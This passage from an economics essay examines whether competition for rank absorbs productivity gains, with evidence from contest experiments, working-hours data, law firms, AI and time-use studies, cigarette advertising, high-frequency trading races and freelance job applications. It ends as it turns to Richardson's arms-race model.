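where $\beta$ measures how steeply rewards rise with perceived ability and $\sigma$ measures how quickly the cost of a signal falls with real ability. The difficulty of the signal appears nowhere in the formula. If a test gets easier, people simply have to score higher to stand out. With $\beta = \sigma = 1$, signalling uses up half the benefit. A tool that helped weak candidates more than strong ones would lower $\sigma$, and if it fell to 0.5, the fraction would rise to two-thirds. These figures leave out the value of the information to employers and others, which Frankel and Kartik find can outweigh the cost if people differ enough in ability.

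### Price competition

Rivals can also compete by giving buyers a better deal. Suppose two firms sell the same product, each unit costs 10 to make, and customers buy from whichever is cheaper. Competition pushes the price down to about 10. If AI halves both firms' costs, they undercut each other until the price is about 5, and the whole saving goes to buyers. If only one firm's costs fall, it can charge just under 10 and make a profit of nearly 5 a unit until the other firm's costs fall too.

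In a pure contest, extra effort gives buyers nothing, because it uses up people's time, electricity and machines only to change who wins. Corchón therefore distinguishes markets, where people trade rights to goods, from contests, where they fight over those rights.

Most real markets mix the two, since effort to beat rivals can also improve the product. Ozdenoren and Erkurt use AI laboratories as an example. Beating competitors matters to a laboratory, but its earnings also depend on how good its result is, and more than one laboratory can profit. Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model leaves this out by fixing the prize.

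Price competition also makes the prize smaller. If the winner can charge well above cost for years, the prize may be 100, and two rivals in Tullock's contest will spend 50 between them. If competition from older or cheaper products holds the winner's profit down to 20, they will spend only 10, and buyers benefit from the lower price. The runner-up's earnings reduce the prize too. If the best product earns 70 and the second-best earns 30, the rivals are competing for the gap of 40 and will spend 20.

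### What people do in laboratory contests

The model assumes that rivals calculate correctly and care only about money. In laboratory versions, people usually spend more than it predicts. Millner and Pratt ran the first one in 1989. Pairs of players competed for $8, so each would spend $2 in equilibrium, but they spent significantly more. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviews 30 such studies. Players overspent significantly in 28 of them, by 10% to 256%, with a median of 72%. In some studies, the average player lost money.

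How much players overspend relative to the equilibrium depends heavily on the experiment's design. Sheremeta's statistical estimate is only about 22% for two players who each start with as much money as the prize is worth. Overspending grows with the number of rivals. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues, it was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. Equilibrium spending also rises with the number of players, so total spending would be about 65% of the prize with two players, about 120% with four and almost three times the prize with nine.

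In one experiment in the review, players spent more on a contest when they had more money. Four players competed for a prize of 120, for which equilibrium spending is 22.5 each. Players given 60 spent 29.3 on average, and players given 40 spent 21.0. The extra money should have made no difference, since 40 was already more than enough to spend the equilibrium amount. Sheremeta attributes the difference to mistakes, since a confused player who picks a number at random will pick a higher one on average if the range is larger. But the review acknowledges that people with more money may also simply be willing to spend more. The relationship also may not hold for large sums. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, describe pooled results from 30 contests in which overspending first rises and then falls as players' starting money grows relative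 to the prize.

Some people also like winning for its own sake. When Sheremeta offered a prize worth nothing, more than 40% of players still paid to compete for it, and those who paid more also tended to spend more when the prize had value. Some may have paid only because the experimenter seemed to expect it.

The model predicts the direction of changes in effort better than it predicts levels. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, finds, as the model predicts, that total effort rises with the prize, does not fall when there are more rivals, and falls when the rivals are unequal or luck matters more. The review does not list the effect of a fall in everyone's cost of effort, which is the change that matters most here, so laboratory support for full absorption is indirect.

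Firms may overspend less than students in a laboratory, for several reasons. Players spend less when they have earned their money than when the experimenter gives it to them, and firms usually have to account for what they spend. Players also stay closer to the equilibrium when they share the prize in proportion to effort than when they compete for it in a lottery, and sharing the prize is more like competition for market share. When two players can talk, they usually agree to spend almost nothing, though competition law often forbids firms to make such agreements. On the other hand, firms are groups, and groups overspend even more than individuals.

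Evidence from outside the laboratory is hard to get because researchers can usually observe only performance, which depends on ability and luck as well as effort. Political donations are an exception, and they are surprisingly small. *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reports that American defence contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence procurement. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because a contractor's prize is its profit, not the full value of the contract. In a better example, $192,000 of contributions from the sugar industry in 1985 helped preserve a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. Even if the industry spent many times as much on lobbying, its total spending would have been a tiny fraction of the subsidy.

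Tullock noticed this puzzle himself and, according to *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, thought that politicians' accountability to voters held such spending down and that each member of an interest group left the others to pay. Neither restraint applies strongly to a company competing for customers, since it keeps what it wins and doesn't need voters' approval. The donations are a good reason not to estimate spending levels from Tullock's formula or the laboratory results, but they are much weaker evidence about whether firms in a market would keep the saving when effort gets cheaper.

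## Working hours after productivity gains

In 1870, workers in most of the countries that industrialised early worked more than 3,000 hours a year, or 60 to 70 hours a week for 50 weeks. Our World in Data's *Are we working more than ever?* (2020) reports that annual hours have since fallen by around 40% in Britain and nearly 60% in Germany, where the average was below 1,500 hours by the 2010s. Dutch workers had four days of holiday a year in 1870 and almost 38 in 2000. If rivalry absorbed every productivity gain, workers would not have gained this free time.

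A change in who is counted may explain some of the fall in working hours, but it can't plausibly explain all of a halving. According to Our World in Data's *Annual working hours per worker* (2025), the figures up to 1938 cover full-time production workers outside farming, while those from 1950 cover everyone with a job, including the self-employed.

### How much became free time

The fall in American working hours looks smaller when the average includes people without jobs. Ramey and Francis (2009) combined employment records, censuses and time-use surveys to estimate how Americans spent their time from 1900 to 2005. Hours per worker fell from 53 a week to under 38, but many more women took paid jobs, so weekly hours per person of working age fell by only five or six. People aged 25 to 54 worked as much in 2005 as in 1900, because the rise in women's hours offset the fall in men's.

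Young people did work less, but nearly all of that time went into school. Competition may have absorbed some of it if, as Hirsch feared, students stayed in school longer to compete for the same jobs. Average leisure for everyone aged 14 and over rose by only about four hours a week. Lifetime leisure grew by almost half, mostly because people lived longer.

For Americans aged 25 to 54, weekly leisure rose by five hours between 1900 and 1980 and then fell back to its 1900 level by 2005. The period from 1980 to 2005 looks more like complete absorption of productivity gains than any other part of the record.

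In 25 countries, hours per person fell by a little under 0.5% a year between 1870 and 1998, according to *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2016), although most of the earliest figures are extrapolations. After 1950, hours kept falling at a similar rate in most rich countries, but showed no clear trend in the United States and Canada.

In *How much will you work in the future?*, Krusell (2016) suggests four reasons for the American exception, none of which depends on people caring about rank: tax cuts in the 1980s, more women in paid work, the baby boomers reaching their prime working years, and stagnant wages for most workers.

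### Why higher pay can lengthen or shorten the week

Suppose someone works 40 hours a week at £20 an hour, and their wage doubles. They can now earn the same £800 in 20 hours, which is a reason to work less (the income effect). But each hour off now means giving up £40 instead of £20, which is a reason to work more (the substitution effect).

Boppart and Krusell argue that the income effect has been slightly stronger for 150 years. In their model, when productivity grows by a factor $\gamma$, hours and consumption change by the factors

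$$\gamma^{-\nu} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \gamma^{1-\nu}$$

so $\nu$ is roughly the share of growth that people take as free time. Krusell reports that productivity rose almost fourfold after the war while hours in rich countries fell by about 0.45% a year. This implies a $\nu$ of about 0.2. At that value, a doubling of productivity cuts hours by 13% and raises consumption by 74%. An eightfold rise would bring the 47-hour American week of 1930 down to 31 hours, about twice what Keynes forecast.

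People therefore took about four-fifths of the gain as goods. That share includes whatever they spent on rank as well as what they spent on things like antibiotics and central heating, and data on hours can't separate the two.

The positional account adds a third influence, which is how much other people spend. Bowles and Park (2005), in *Emulation, Inequality, and Work Hours*, take the idea from the economist Thorstein Veblen, who argued in 1899 that people try to live like those richer than themselves. In the simplest version of their model, a person works

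$$h = \frac{1}{\delta} + v\,\frac{\tilde c}{w}$$

hours, where $\delta$ is how much the person dislikes work, $w$ is the hourly wage, $\tilde c$ is what a richer group spends and $v$ is how strongly the person compares.

Suppose someone would work 30 hours a week if they didn't compare themselves with a richer group. If $v$ is 0.1 and the richer group spends 120 times this person's hourly wage each week, the comparison adds 12 hours, so the person works 42. If everyone's pay and spending double, the ratio doesn't change and the person still works 42 hours. If the richer group's spending rises by a quarter while the person's wage stays the same, the person works 45 hours.

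Hours that stay constant after a shared productivity gain are poor evidence of rivalry. In this model, hours would stay at 30 even if nobody compared themselves with others, because the income and substitution effects cancel. Rivalry becomes detectable when the gains are unequal.

### Inequality and hours

Bowles and Park tested this prediction with data from ten rich countries between 1963 and 1998. They measured inequality mainly by comparing earnings at the 90th percentile with median earnings. They controlled for permanent differences between countries, changes common to all ten, income, wages, unemployment and women's share of employment.

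A rise of one standard deviation in this measure of inequality was associated with 3.4% longer hours, compared with 2.2% and 1.8% for two other measures. Taken literally, the main estimate accounts for 59% of the gap in hours between the United States and Sweden in 1992. It could also help explain why Germans, who worked 231 hours a year more than Americans in 1960, worked 365 fewer by 1998.

Long hours might cause inequality instead, for example if high earners choose to work more. Bowles and Park got almost the same results when they used the previous year's inequality, but this is a weak test because inequality changes slowly. In a more convincing companion American study, Park found that wives' participation in paid work varied with inequality among men of similar age in the same area, and wives' jobs could hardly have caused that inequality.

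Another explanation, from the economists Linda Bell and Richard Freeman, is that unequal pay rewards hard work. Where a promotion brings a large raise, people work longer to get it, whether or not they want to live like the rich. Both explanations predict longer hours in more unequal countries, so the correlation alone can't distinguish between them. The difference matters less than it seems to for whether competition absorbs productivity gains, because people seeking a fixed number of promotions are competing for relative position even if they feel no envy.

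The model also assumes that people choose their hours. Bowles and Park defend this with surveys in which most employees preferred their current pay and hours to fewer hours for less money. But the respondents were considering a change that their rivals would not make. Smith would also refuse the safe job as long as Jones kept the risky one, so the survey answers don't rule out a rat race.

### Long hours as a signal

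Law firms offer a more direct case of competition for rank. In *Rat Race Redux*, Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996) note that partners in a large firm share its income, so a partner who slackens lives partly off the others. The partners therefore want to promote the associates (junior lawyers) who are inclined to work hard. They can't observe this inclination, so they judge it by billable hours, and to win promotion, associates work longer hours than is efficient.

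The following example uses invented numbers to show what a new tool could do here. Suppose any associate values a partnership at 100. A hard-working associate loses 4 for each weekly hour worked beyond 45, and an ordinary one loses 10. If the firm promotes people who work 55 hours, an ordinary associate would lose 100 to gain 100, and so has no reason to try. A hard-working associate loses 40 and gets promoted.

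If a tool makes every hour half as tiring, an ordinary associate gives up only 50 to work 55 hours, so the firm has to require 65 hours to tell ordinary and hard-working associates apart. The hard-working associate again gives up 40, so the longer week absorbs the whole benefit. Hours also rise to 65 if the tool leaves work as tiring as before but makes a partnership worth 200.

Landers and colleagues found support for their account in data they collected from only two large firms, but later surveys fit their account. In an online ABA Journal poll reported by the legal news site Above the Law, 84.2% of 2,377 associates said they would accept less pay for lower billable-hour requirements. The poll was unscientific, and people who are tired of a demanding employer would give the same answer without any rat race. Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours*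 reports that among partners, billable hours alone did not predict higher pay, but bringing in clients and charging higher rates did. This is roughly as expected if hours matter most as a test for promotion.

Some professions have avoided the problem by organising work differently. Harford cites the economist Claudia Goldin, who calls jobs "greedy" when they pay disproportionately well for long hours and constant availability, as in corporate law and investment banking. In pharmacy and primary care, by contrast, jobs and computer systems make it easy for one well-paid professional to hand work over to another. One person working 60 hours is then worth about as much to an employer as two people working 30 each, so long hours earn no premium.

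### Time diaries before and after ChatGPT

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed evidence on AI and working hours. It uses the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for the previous day in 15-minute intervals. The sample covers about 124,000 people aged 16 to 65 from 2004 to 2023 and excludes the technology sector. On average, they worked 35.2 hours and had 55.3 hours of leisure a week.

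To measure how exposed occupations are to AI, Jiang and colleagues took about 9,000 of the most cited AI patents since 2000. They had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how closely each patent matched each occupation's tasks in the year of the patent. They also had it classify whether the invention would complement the workers, substitute for them or do neither. They then ranked the occupations by their total scores over five years. Computer systems managers and management analysts are among the most exposed, and dancers, barbers and meat packers are among the least.

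To study the effect of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the paper compared 2023 with 2022 using an existing measure of exposure to generative AI. Workers at the 75th percentile of exposure gained 3.75 hours of work a week and lost 3.85 hours of leisure, relative to workers at the 25th percentile. The increase in work is more than a tenth of the average work week.

An effect this large calls for caution, because the estimate is based on about 8,000 people and the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 6.6 hours. A survey that Jiang and colleagues cite found that only a third of organisations had adopted generative AI in 2023, so the effect on actual users would have to be even larger. The data also cover only one year before and one year after, so any other change in the same occupations in 2023, such as new rules about working from home, could look like an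 effect of ChatGPT.

The longer record gives smaller and more believable estimates. Between 2004 and 2023, people in occupations at the 75th percentile of AI exposure worked 2.25 hours a week more than people at the 25th, after adjusting for age, education, industry and other characteristics. Comparing each occupation with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between occupations, reduces this to 1.15 hours. Almost all the leisure people lost was away from screens, such as relaxing, socialising and travelling. Time on television, games and recreational computing hardly changed.

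Jiang and colleagues test three explanations. One is that when AI makes an hour of work more productive, employers will pay more for it and workers may choose to work more hours. Both hours and hourly wages rose more in jobs that AI complements. Within an occupation, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of complementarity was associated with about 2.3% higher hourly pay and 1.3 more hours of work a week.

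Monitoring is the next explanation. When offices closed in 2020, employers adopted software that tracks people working at home. Among jobs that can be done remotely, weekly working hours after 2020 rose by 2.2 hours more in jobs at the 75th percentile of exposure to AI monitoring than in those at the 25th. Self-employed people, who have no boss to watch them, showed no such effect. In reviews on the website Glassdoor, employees in more exposed occupations complained more about surveillance.

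The last explanation is bargaining power. Workers who capture much of the gain become richer and can take more leisure, but those who capture little lack this reason to work less. The table gives the effect on weekly hours of moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of complementarity, calculated from the paper's estimates.

| Condition | Where it does not hold | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
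| Many employers hire for the occupation locally | +1.55 | +0.8 |
| Employers struggle to keep staff | +2.05 | −0.85 |
| The industry's products differ from one another | +1.25 | +0.65 |
| A few firms make most of the industry's sales | +1.4 | −0.15 |

Hours rose less, or not at all, where employers had to compete for workers. According to the abstract, the effect is strongest in "competitive labor and product markets", but a competitive labour market here means one where workers have little bargaining power.

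The effect was stronger where firms faced closer competition in their product markets, although the difference in the third row is not statistically significant. Jiang and colleagues explain that competition passes the gain on to customers through lower prices and better products, which leaves firms little to share with staff. This is an example of the case described in the first section, where a gain leaves no slack but isn't wasted.

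### Inside one company

A study at the University of California, Berkeley shows how the working day can lengthen without managers ordering it. Aruna Ranganathan and Maggie Ye followed a 200-person American technology company for eight months in 2025 and interviewed more than 40 people. According to ITPro, the company offered everyone subscriptions to AI tools but didn't require their use.

Ye told Laura Counts, a writer at Berkeley's business school, that employees took on tasks that had belonged to colleagues or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening. They also kept several pieces of work going at once, some by running AI agents in parallel. They often enjoyed this at the time, but looking back, some said they felt busier and less able to switch off. In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, the programmer Simon Willison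 (2026) recognises the pattern and calls the productivity boost exhausting.

Most of this has little to do with rank. People did more because starting a task had become easy and they liked doing it. Rivalry may come in later. Ye warns that expectations can gradually rise until extra effort becomes the norm. An employee who keeps to the old pace then looks slow by comparison. The study has no comparison group and covers a single company in an industry where enthusiasm for AI is unusually high, so it is better evidence of how intensification happens than of how common it is.

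Danish data suggest that AI chatbots had not yet changed working hours enough to show up in payroll records. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average, and most said they spent it on other work. The chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%.

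The Danish result is hard to reconcile with the American estimate of an extra 3.75 hours a week. Part of the gap may come from what the two studies measure, since work done informally at home can appear in a time diary but not in a payroll record. Denmark's strong unions may also contribute, as the American results suggest that bargaining power protects free time. Still, the Danish study is larger and uses people's reports of their actual AI use, so it is more likely that the American figure for ChatGPT is too high than that the Danish figure is badly wrong.

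### Rivalry or a better return on work?

Only the law-firm study looks directly at people who work longer to outrank colleagues, and it covers one profession with an unusual way of sharing income. The evidence on inequality is broader but fits more than one explanation. The AI studies offer some support for monitoring, weak bargaining power and higher returns to work as explanations for longer hours, but hardly any for rivalry between workers. Fear of losing one's job to a colleague, as in Harford's example of the ten programmers, doesn't seem to have driven the American results. Workers in more exposed occupations neither lost their jobs more often nor complained more about job security. But those data end in 2023, before AI could do most of a programmer's work.

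It is also hard to tell from wages and hours whether people work longer because of higher returns or because of rivalry. An extra hour may pay better because it produces more, or because it helps someone win a promotion that a colleague would otherwise have got. The extra work makes society richer in the first case, but in the second it mostly changes who gets the promotion. To separate the two, researchers would need to know whether hours rise more where promotions are scarce, or whether people would accept shorter hours if their colleagues had to as well.

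### Shorter weeks

Trials of a shorter week come closest to the second of these tests, because everyone in the workplace cuts their hours together. In 2022, 61 British companies with about 2,900 employees tried a shorter week at full pay for six months. The research organisation Autonomy reported that revenue stayed broadly steady and that 56 of the companies kept the shorter week afterwards. At least in these companies, staff took a productivity gain as free time, and the companies didn't quickly lose out to rivals with longer weeks.

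However, the companies had volunteered, and a company that expected to lose customers was unlikely to sign up. Part of the benefit may also be positional, because a company with a four-day week can attract good staff from companies without one. This advantage would disappear if every company adopted a four-day week.

Iceland's trials, from 2015 to 2019, covered about 2,500 public employees, most of whom went from 40 hours a week to 35 or 36 without losing pay. Public offices have few competitors, so the trials provide little evidence about rivalry. The agreements that unions negotiated afterward are more relevant because many employers faced the same change at once. These agreements gave about 86% of the country's workers shorter hours or the right to ask for them.

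Earlier reductions in working hours also relied partly on laws limiting them, which Our World in Data lists alongside productivity among the causes of the long decline. The economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns, who compiled its early figures, found that workers' power and inequality affected hours before 1913 about as much as they did after 1970. The long decline therefore shows that societies can turn productivity into free time, but it doesn't show that workers or firms would have cut hours as much if each had acted alone.

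## Advertising, trading speed and job applications

Advertising, share trading and job applications show rivalry more directly than working hours do, because researchers can observe much of what rivals do to get ahead. In the United States, a law even stopped every cigarette company at once from using its main form of advertising.

### Cigarette advertising and the 1971 ban

An advertisement can tell people about a product they would have missed, or bring new buyers into a market. It can also move customers from one brand to another, which economists call combative advertising. When two brands do this to each other equally, neither gains customers, just as none of the job candidates gained an edge when they all bought better suits. Most advertising does some of each. One way to tell how much is combative is to check whether total sales rise when total advertising does.

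American cigarette advertising around 1970 seems close to the combative case. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand for cigarettes, either before or after the 1971 ban on television and radio commercials. According to a Cato Institute article, smoking per person fell by 1.6% a year between 1964 and 1970, and the companies advertised more fiercely to keep their shares of the shrinking market.

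Television and radio carried about 70% of the industry's advertising before the ban. If all of it was combative, the ban should have worked like a limit on effort in a contest, with every company spending less and keeping the saving. Spending fell sharply at first, and companies moved some of it to print. But Qi (2011), in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, reports that spending passed its old level within five years. The published version attributes 74% of the later increase to industry dynamics (changes in companies' positions and incentives over time) and 26% to learning.

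Tullock's formula shows how a partial ban could save money only for a while. In an invented example, two companies compete for a prize of 100, and the exponent $r$, which measures how sensitive the contest is to effort, is 1. Together they spend 50. If a ban pushes them into print advertising, which is worse at winning customers, $r$ might fall to 0.6 and spending to 30. As the companies get better at print advertising, $r$ rises again. If it returns to 1 and the prize has meanwhile grown to 120, they spend 60. *Tobacco Advertising* (Saffer and Chaloupka, 1999) likewise predicts that the ban on outdoor advertising in the American tobacco settlement will change total advertising spending very little.

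Studies disagree about whether the ban on cigarette TV advertising raised the industry's profits. Mitchell and Mulherin (1988) used share prices and concluded that the industry gained. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, also found higher profits. Johnson and colleagues (1991) and Lamdin (1999) used share prices too, but found no gain. Share prices react only to news, and investors may have expected the ban well before it became law, so estimates based on them may miss some of its effect.

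Even if profits did rise, the companies may have gained because smokers heard fewer warnings, rather than because they saved money on a wasteful contest. Since 1967, broadcasters had been airing anti-smoking messages under a federal fairness rule. The ban greatly reduced this airtime, which in 1970 was worth about $75 million, a third as much as the industry's own commercials.

Cigarette companies may also have gained at their customers' expense. Eckard concluded that the ban reduced competition between them, and the 1999 study similarly found that advertising had stimulated competition before 1971. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that buyers stuck more to their usual brands after the ban, which would tend to keep market shares stable and make it harder for small brands to grow. But it also found that demand became more sensitive to price, which should have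 encouraged companies to charge less. There is good evidence that much cigarette advertising was combative, but that doesn't mean all of it was wasted.

The cigarette industry also provides a surprisingly good argument for advertising. According to an article in the magazine Regulation (1986), cigarette companies once competed with blunt advertisements about the health effects of smoking. Smaller firms used them to take business from larger ones, even though the advertisements reminded smokers of the danger and hurt the industry as a whole. The article says this rivalry also brought rapid changes in cigarette design, until regulation by the Federal Trade Commission stopped it. Low-tar cigarettes later proved to protect smokers much less than people had hoped, so the companies were competing partly to look safe. Still, if they had been able to agree on their advertising, they would have been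 very unlikely to mention health effects such as throat irritation.

### Advertising's share of the economy

Since the 1920s, most estimates have put American advertising at between 1% and 3% of national output. Worldwide, advertising revenue in 2025 was a little over a trillion dollars, or about 1% of output. Radio, television and the internet each gave companies new ways to reach customers, but none led to a lasting collapse in advertising's share of output. This is roughly what the contest formula predicts if the prize grows with the economy. But we would also see this if companies needed to spend a steady fraction of their sales telling people about their products, so the share alone can't show how much advertising is waste.

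AI makes advertisements cheaper to produce and target, but it doesn't give people more time to look at them. Suppose a company spends 20 on making an advertisement and 80 on the space to show it. If AI halves the production cost, the company saves 10. If all its rivals save 10 too and they all bid the savings on the same space, each gets the same space as before but pays 90 for it. Competition has then passed the advertisers' whole gain to the websites and television channels that sell the space. Some of it may pay for programmes or search engines that people use for free.

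### Races between traders

High-frequency trading firms use computers to trade in fractions of a second. Suppose one firm offers shares at £10.00, and public news then makes them worth £10.02. The firm will try to cancel its offer, while others try to buy at the old price. They all have the same news, so the outcome depends on whose message reaches the exchange first. Economists call profiting from this speed advantage latency arbitrage.

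Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a futures contract and a fund that both follow the S&P 500 index of American shares. When the price of the futures contract rises, a fast trader can sell it and buy the fund before the fund's price catches up. Traders became many times faster between 2005 and 2011. According to a summary of the paper's main result by the Richmond Fed, part of the American central bank, these opportunities lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but were just as profitable.

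Such races are harder to measure across a whole market because ordinary exchange records leave out failed orders. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* compares this to seeing only the winner of a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) avoids this problem by using every message to and from the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies on 43 trading days in 2015. It counts a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

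They found about 537 races a day for the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, and these races made up 22% of trading volume. The winner most often beat the next participant by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about £2, and in roughly a fifth of races the winning trade had lost money a second later. Together, though, the races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. It relies on nine weeks of data from one exchange, collected more than a decade ago.

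Firms may spend more or less than this $5 billion competing for it. They pay for microwave links, undersea cables, specialised hardware, skilled staff and space on the roofs of exchanges, but Aquilina and colleagues don't estimate the total. Theory suggests that rivals could spend nearly the whole prize if the fastest firm always won. Real races involve a little more luck. In about 4% of them, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's, but the exchange's computers processed it first. Six firms also won 82% of the races, and they may keep a good part of the money as profit. Some of what firms spend goes to exchanges for faster data and space near the exchanges' computers, which is partly a transfer of money rather than a use of resources.

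Other investors pay for the races too. A firm that offers to trade at a fixed price will sometimes lose to a faster one, so it charges everyone a little more. The extra charge is about £5 on a £100,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that without the races, the cost of trading immediately would fall by 17%. They think this matters to large investors, but ordinary households needn't worry about it when saving for retirement.

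### How batch auctions remove the prize

The prize exists because exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and match them all at a single price.

This removes most of the reward for speed in two ways. First, a lead of 10 microseconds over another firm matters only when news arrives in a particular 10-microsecond window near the end of the interval. A tenth of a second is 100,000 microseconds, so that happens about once in 10,000 times. The rest of the time, the firm offering shares at £10.00 can cancel before the auction. Second, if it doesn't cancel, the firms that want its shares have to outbid one another, which pushes the price up to about £10.02. The seller then gets the money that the fastest buyer would have won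 under the present rules.

In a letter to the American futures regulator, the same three economists added that batching would remove the incentive to make trading software less robust so that it runs faster. They also expected batching to make brief, sudden market crashes less likely. If they are right, the speed race has reduced traders' safety margins as well as costing them money.

Fast trading has benefits. Trading became much cheaper when computers replaced people on trading floors, and fast firms also offer prices at which others can trade. The six leading firms in London supplied 42% of the offers that race winners took. But most of the fall in trading costs came before the late 2000s, and firms have since moved from racing in thousandths of a second to millionths. It is hard to see what investors gain from that last improvement. Batch auctions would keep the computers and remove only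 the reward for being a few millionths of a second ahead, which gives firms that profit from the races an incentive to keep the present rules.

### Job applications when anyone can write a good letter

Job applicants also compete with each other, but a carefully written application can usefully signal to an employer that the applicant is able and interested. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. They used data on 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored each application from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely it addressed the specific job.

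Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in an application's score as much as a $26 price cut, on jobs worth $30 to $250. By 2024, that value had fallen to about $15. The average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, but a high score meant less. When applicants used the website's own AI writing tool, those who spent longer on an application tended to get lower scores.

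Applicants spent less time on each application but sent many more of them:

| Average on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.9 | 62.7 |
| Minutes per application | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| Applicants' total minutes per job | about 43 | about 68 |
| Applications the employer seriously considered | about 12 | about 17 |

The total is the first row multiplied by the second. It is rough because the time is missing for many applications and the later average covers only the spring and summer of 2024. Even so, applicants as a group appear to have spent more time competing for each job after AI made applying easier. The chance that any one application would succeed fell by more than half, and most of the extra applications probably went unread. AI may not be the only cause, since the website also attracted many newcomers who had never won a job there.

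Galdin and Silbert isolated the effect of losing the signal by modelling the market before ChatGPT and simulating what would happen if letters took no effort to write and gave employers no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to need higher pay, so they lost out when everyone had to compete mainly on price. Wages fell by 5%, and workers were worse off overall despite the time they saved on writing. Employers were slightly better off, because lower wages made up for worse hires. The combined loss to workers and employers was only 1%, so the main effect was to change who got the work.

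Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how real employers on the same website behaved when it introduced its AI writing tool in April 2023. The link between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. Employers relied more on applicants' work histories, and the link between reputation and replies strengthened by 22%. Wages and the number of jobs filled did not visibly change. This is more reassuring than the simulation, but total hiring can stay the same while the work goes to different people. Relying on work histories also favours established workers over newcomers, who have none.

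Experiments elsewhere have found similar effects. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't get them more interviews. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. In a study described by Columbia Business School, AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4–9%, much less than the complete loss of the signal that Galdin and Silbert simulated.

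These results differ from the signalling model in which an easier test makes people aim for a higher score. That model assumes that abler people still find a high score easier to get. If a tool writes a good letter for anyone, a better letter no longer shows that the applicant is abler, and employers start to ignore letters. Applicants then waste less effort on each letter, but employers lose information and applicants compete on other things, such as reputation or the number of applications.

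### How well the contest formula fits

| | Cigarette advertising | Trading races | Job applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gains** | Sellers of advertising space, and customers if rivalry lowers prices | A few fast firms and those who sell them speed | Weaker applicants and, slightly, employers |
| **What is wasted** | Spending that only moves customers between brands; no reliable total | Spending on tiny gains in speed, for a prize of about $5 billion a year | Time spent on unread applications, and worse matches |
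| **Support for the formula** | Moderate: spending recovered after the ban, but advertising also affected competition | Good for a fixed prize; spending is unmeasured | Weak: total time seems to have risen, and the signal lost value |

The formula fits trading best because the prize hardly depends on how fast the traders are. In advertising and job applications, effort also changes what customers or employers know, which the formula leaves out. The formula predicts that applicants' total effort per job would have stayed almost the same even with twice as many applicants, but the total time they spent seems to have risen by more than half.

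The formula is more useful for judging restrictions. The cigarette ban blocked one kind of effort but left the prize in place, so companies found other ways to compete for it. Batch auctions would remove most of the prize, so traders would have little reason to look for another way to be first. Freelancer.com instead limits the number of applications. In 2023, free members could send 6 a month, and members who paid $8.95 could send 100. Cui and colleagues think these limits may explain why they saw no large increase in applications in the months after the writing tool arrived. On LinkedIn, a much larger jobs website, applications rose by 45% in a year.

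## Arms races between states

Governments can ban cigarette commercials or redesign a stock exchange, but no higher authority can change the rules when governments compete with one another. Military strength is also more positional than almost anything a household buys. A country with 200 tanks is strong if its neighbour has 50 and weak if its neighbour has 1,000. *Robert Frank (2008) on Positional Externalities* (2015), a summary of the paper with the tailored suits example, calls the quality of a country's military "almost a completely relative concept".

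The benefits of military spending aren't purely relative, since soldiers also rescue people from floods and protect governments from revolts. But larger arsenals can also do harm. Homeowners at least get more room when every house on their street gets bigger, whereas if two hostile neighbouring states both double their arsenals, neither gains on the other and a war between them would probably kill more people.

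### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, tried to describe how such rivals react to each other. His model follows two countries with arms $x$ and $y$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h$$

The left-hand sides show how fast each country's arms are growing. In the first equation, $ky$ is the country's reaction to its rival's arms. The term $-ax$ is the slowdown caused by the cost of its own arms, which Richardson called fatigue. The constant $g$ is its grievance against the rival, which is negative if the country is content. The second equation has the same terms for the other country.

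Arms stop changing when

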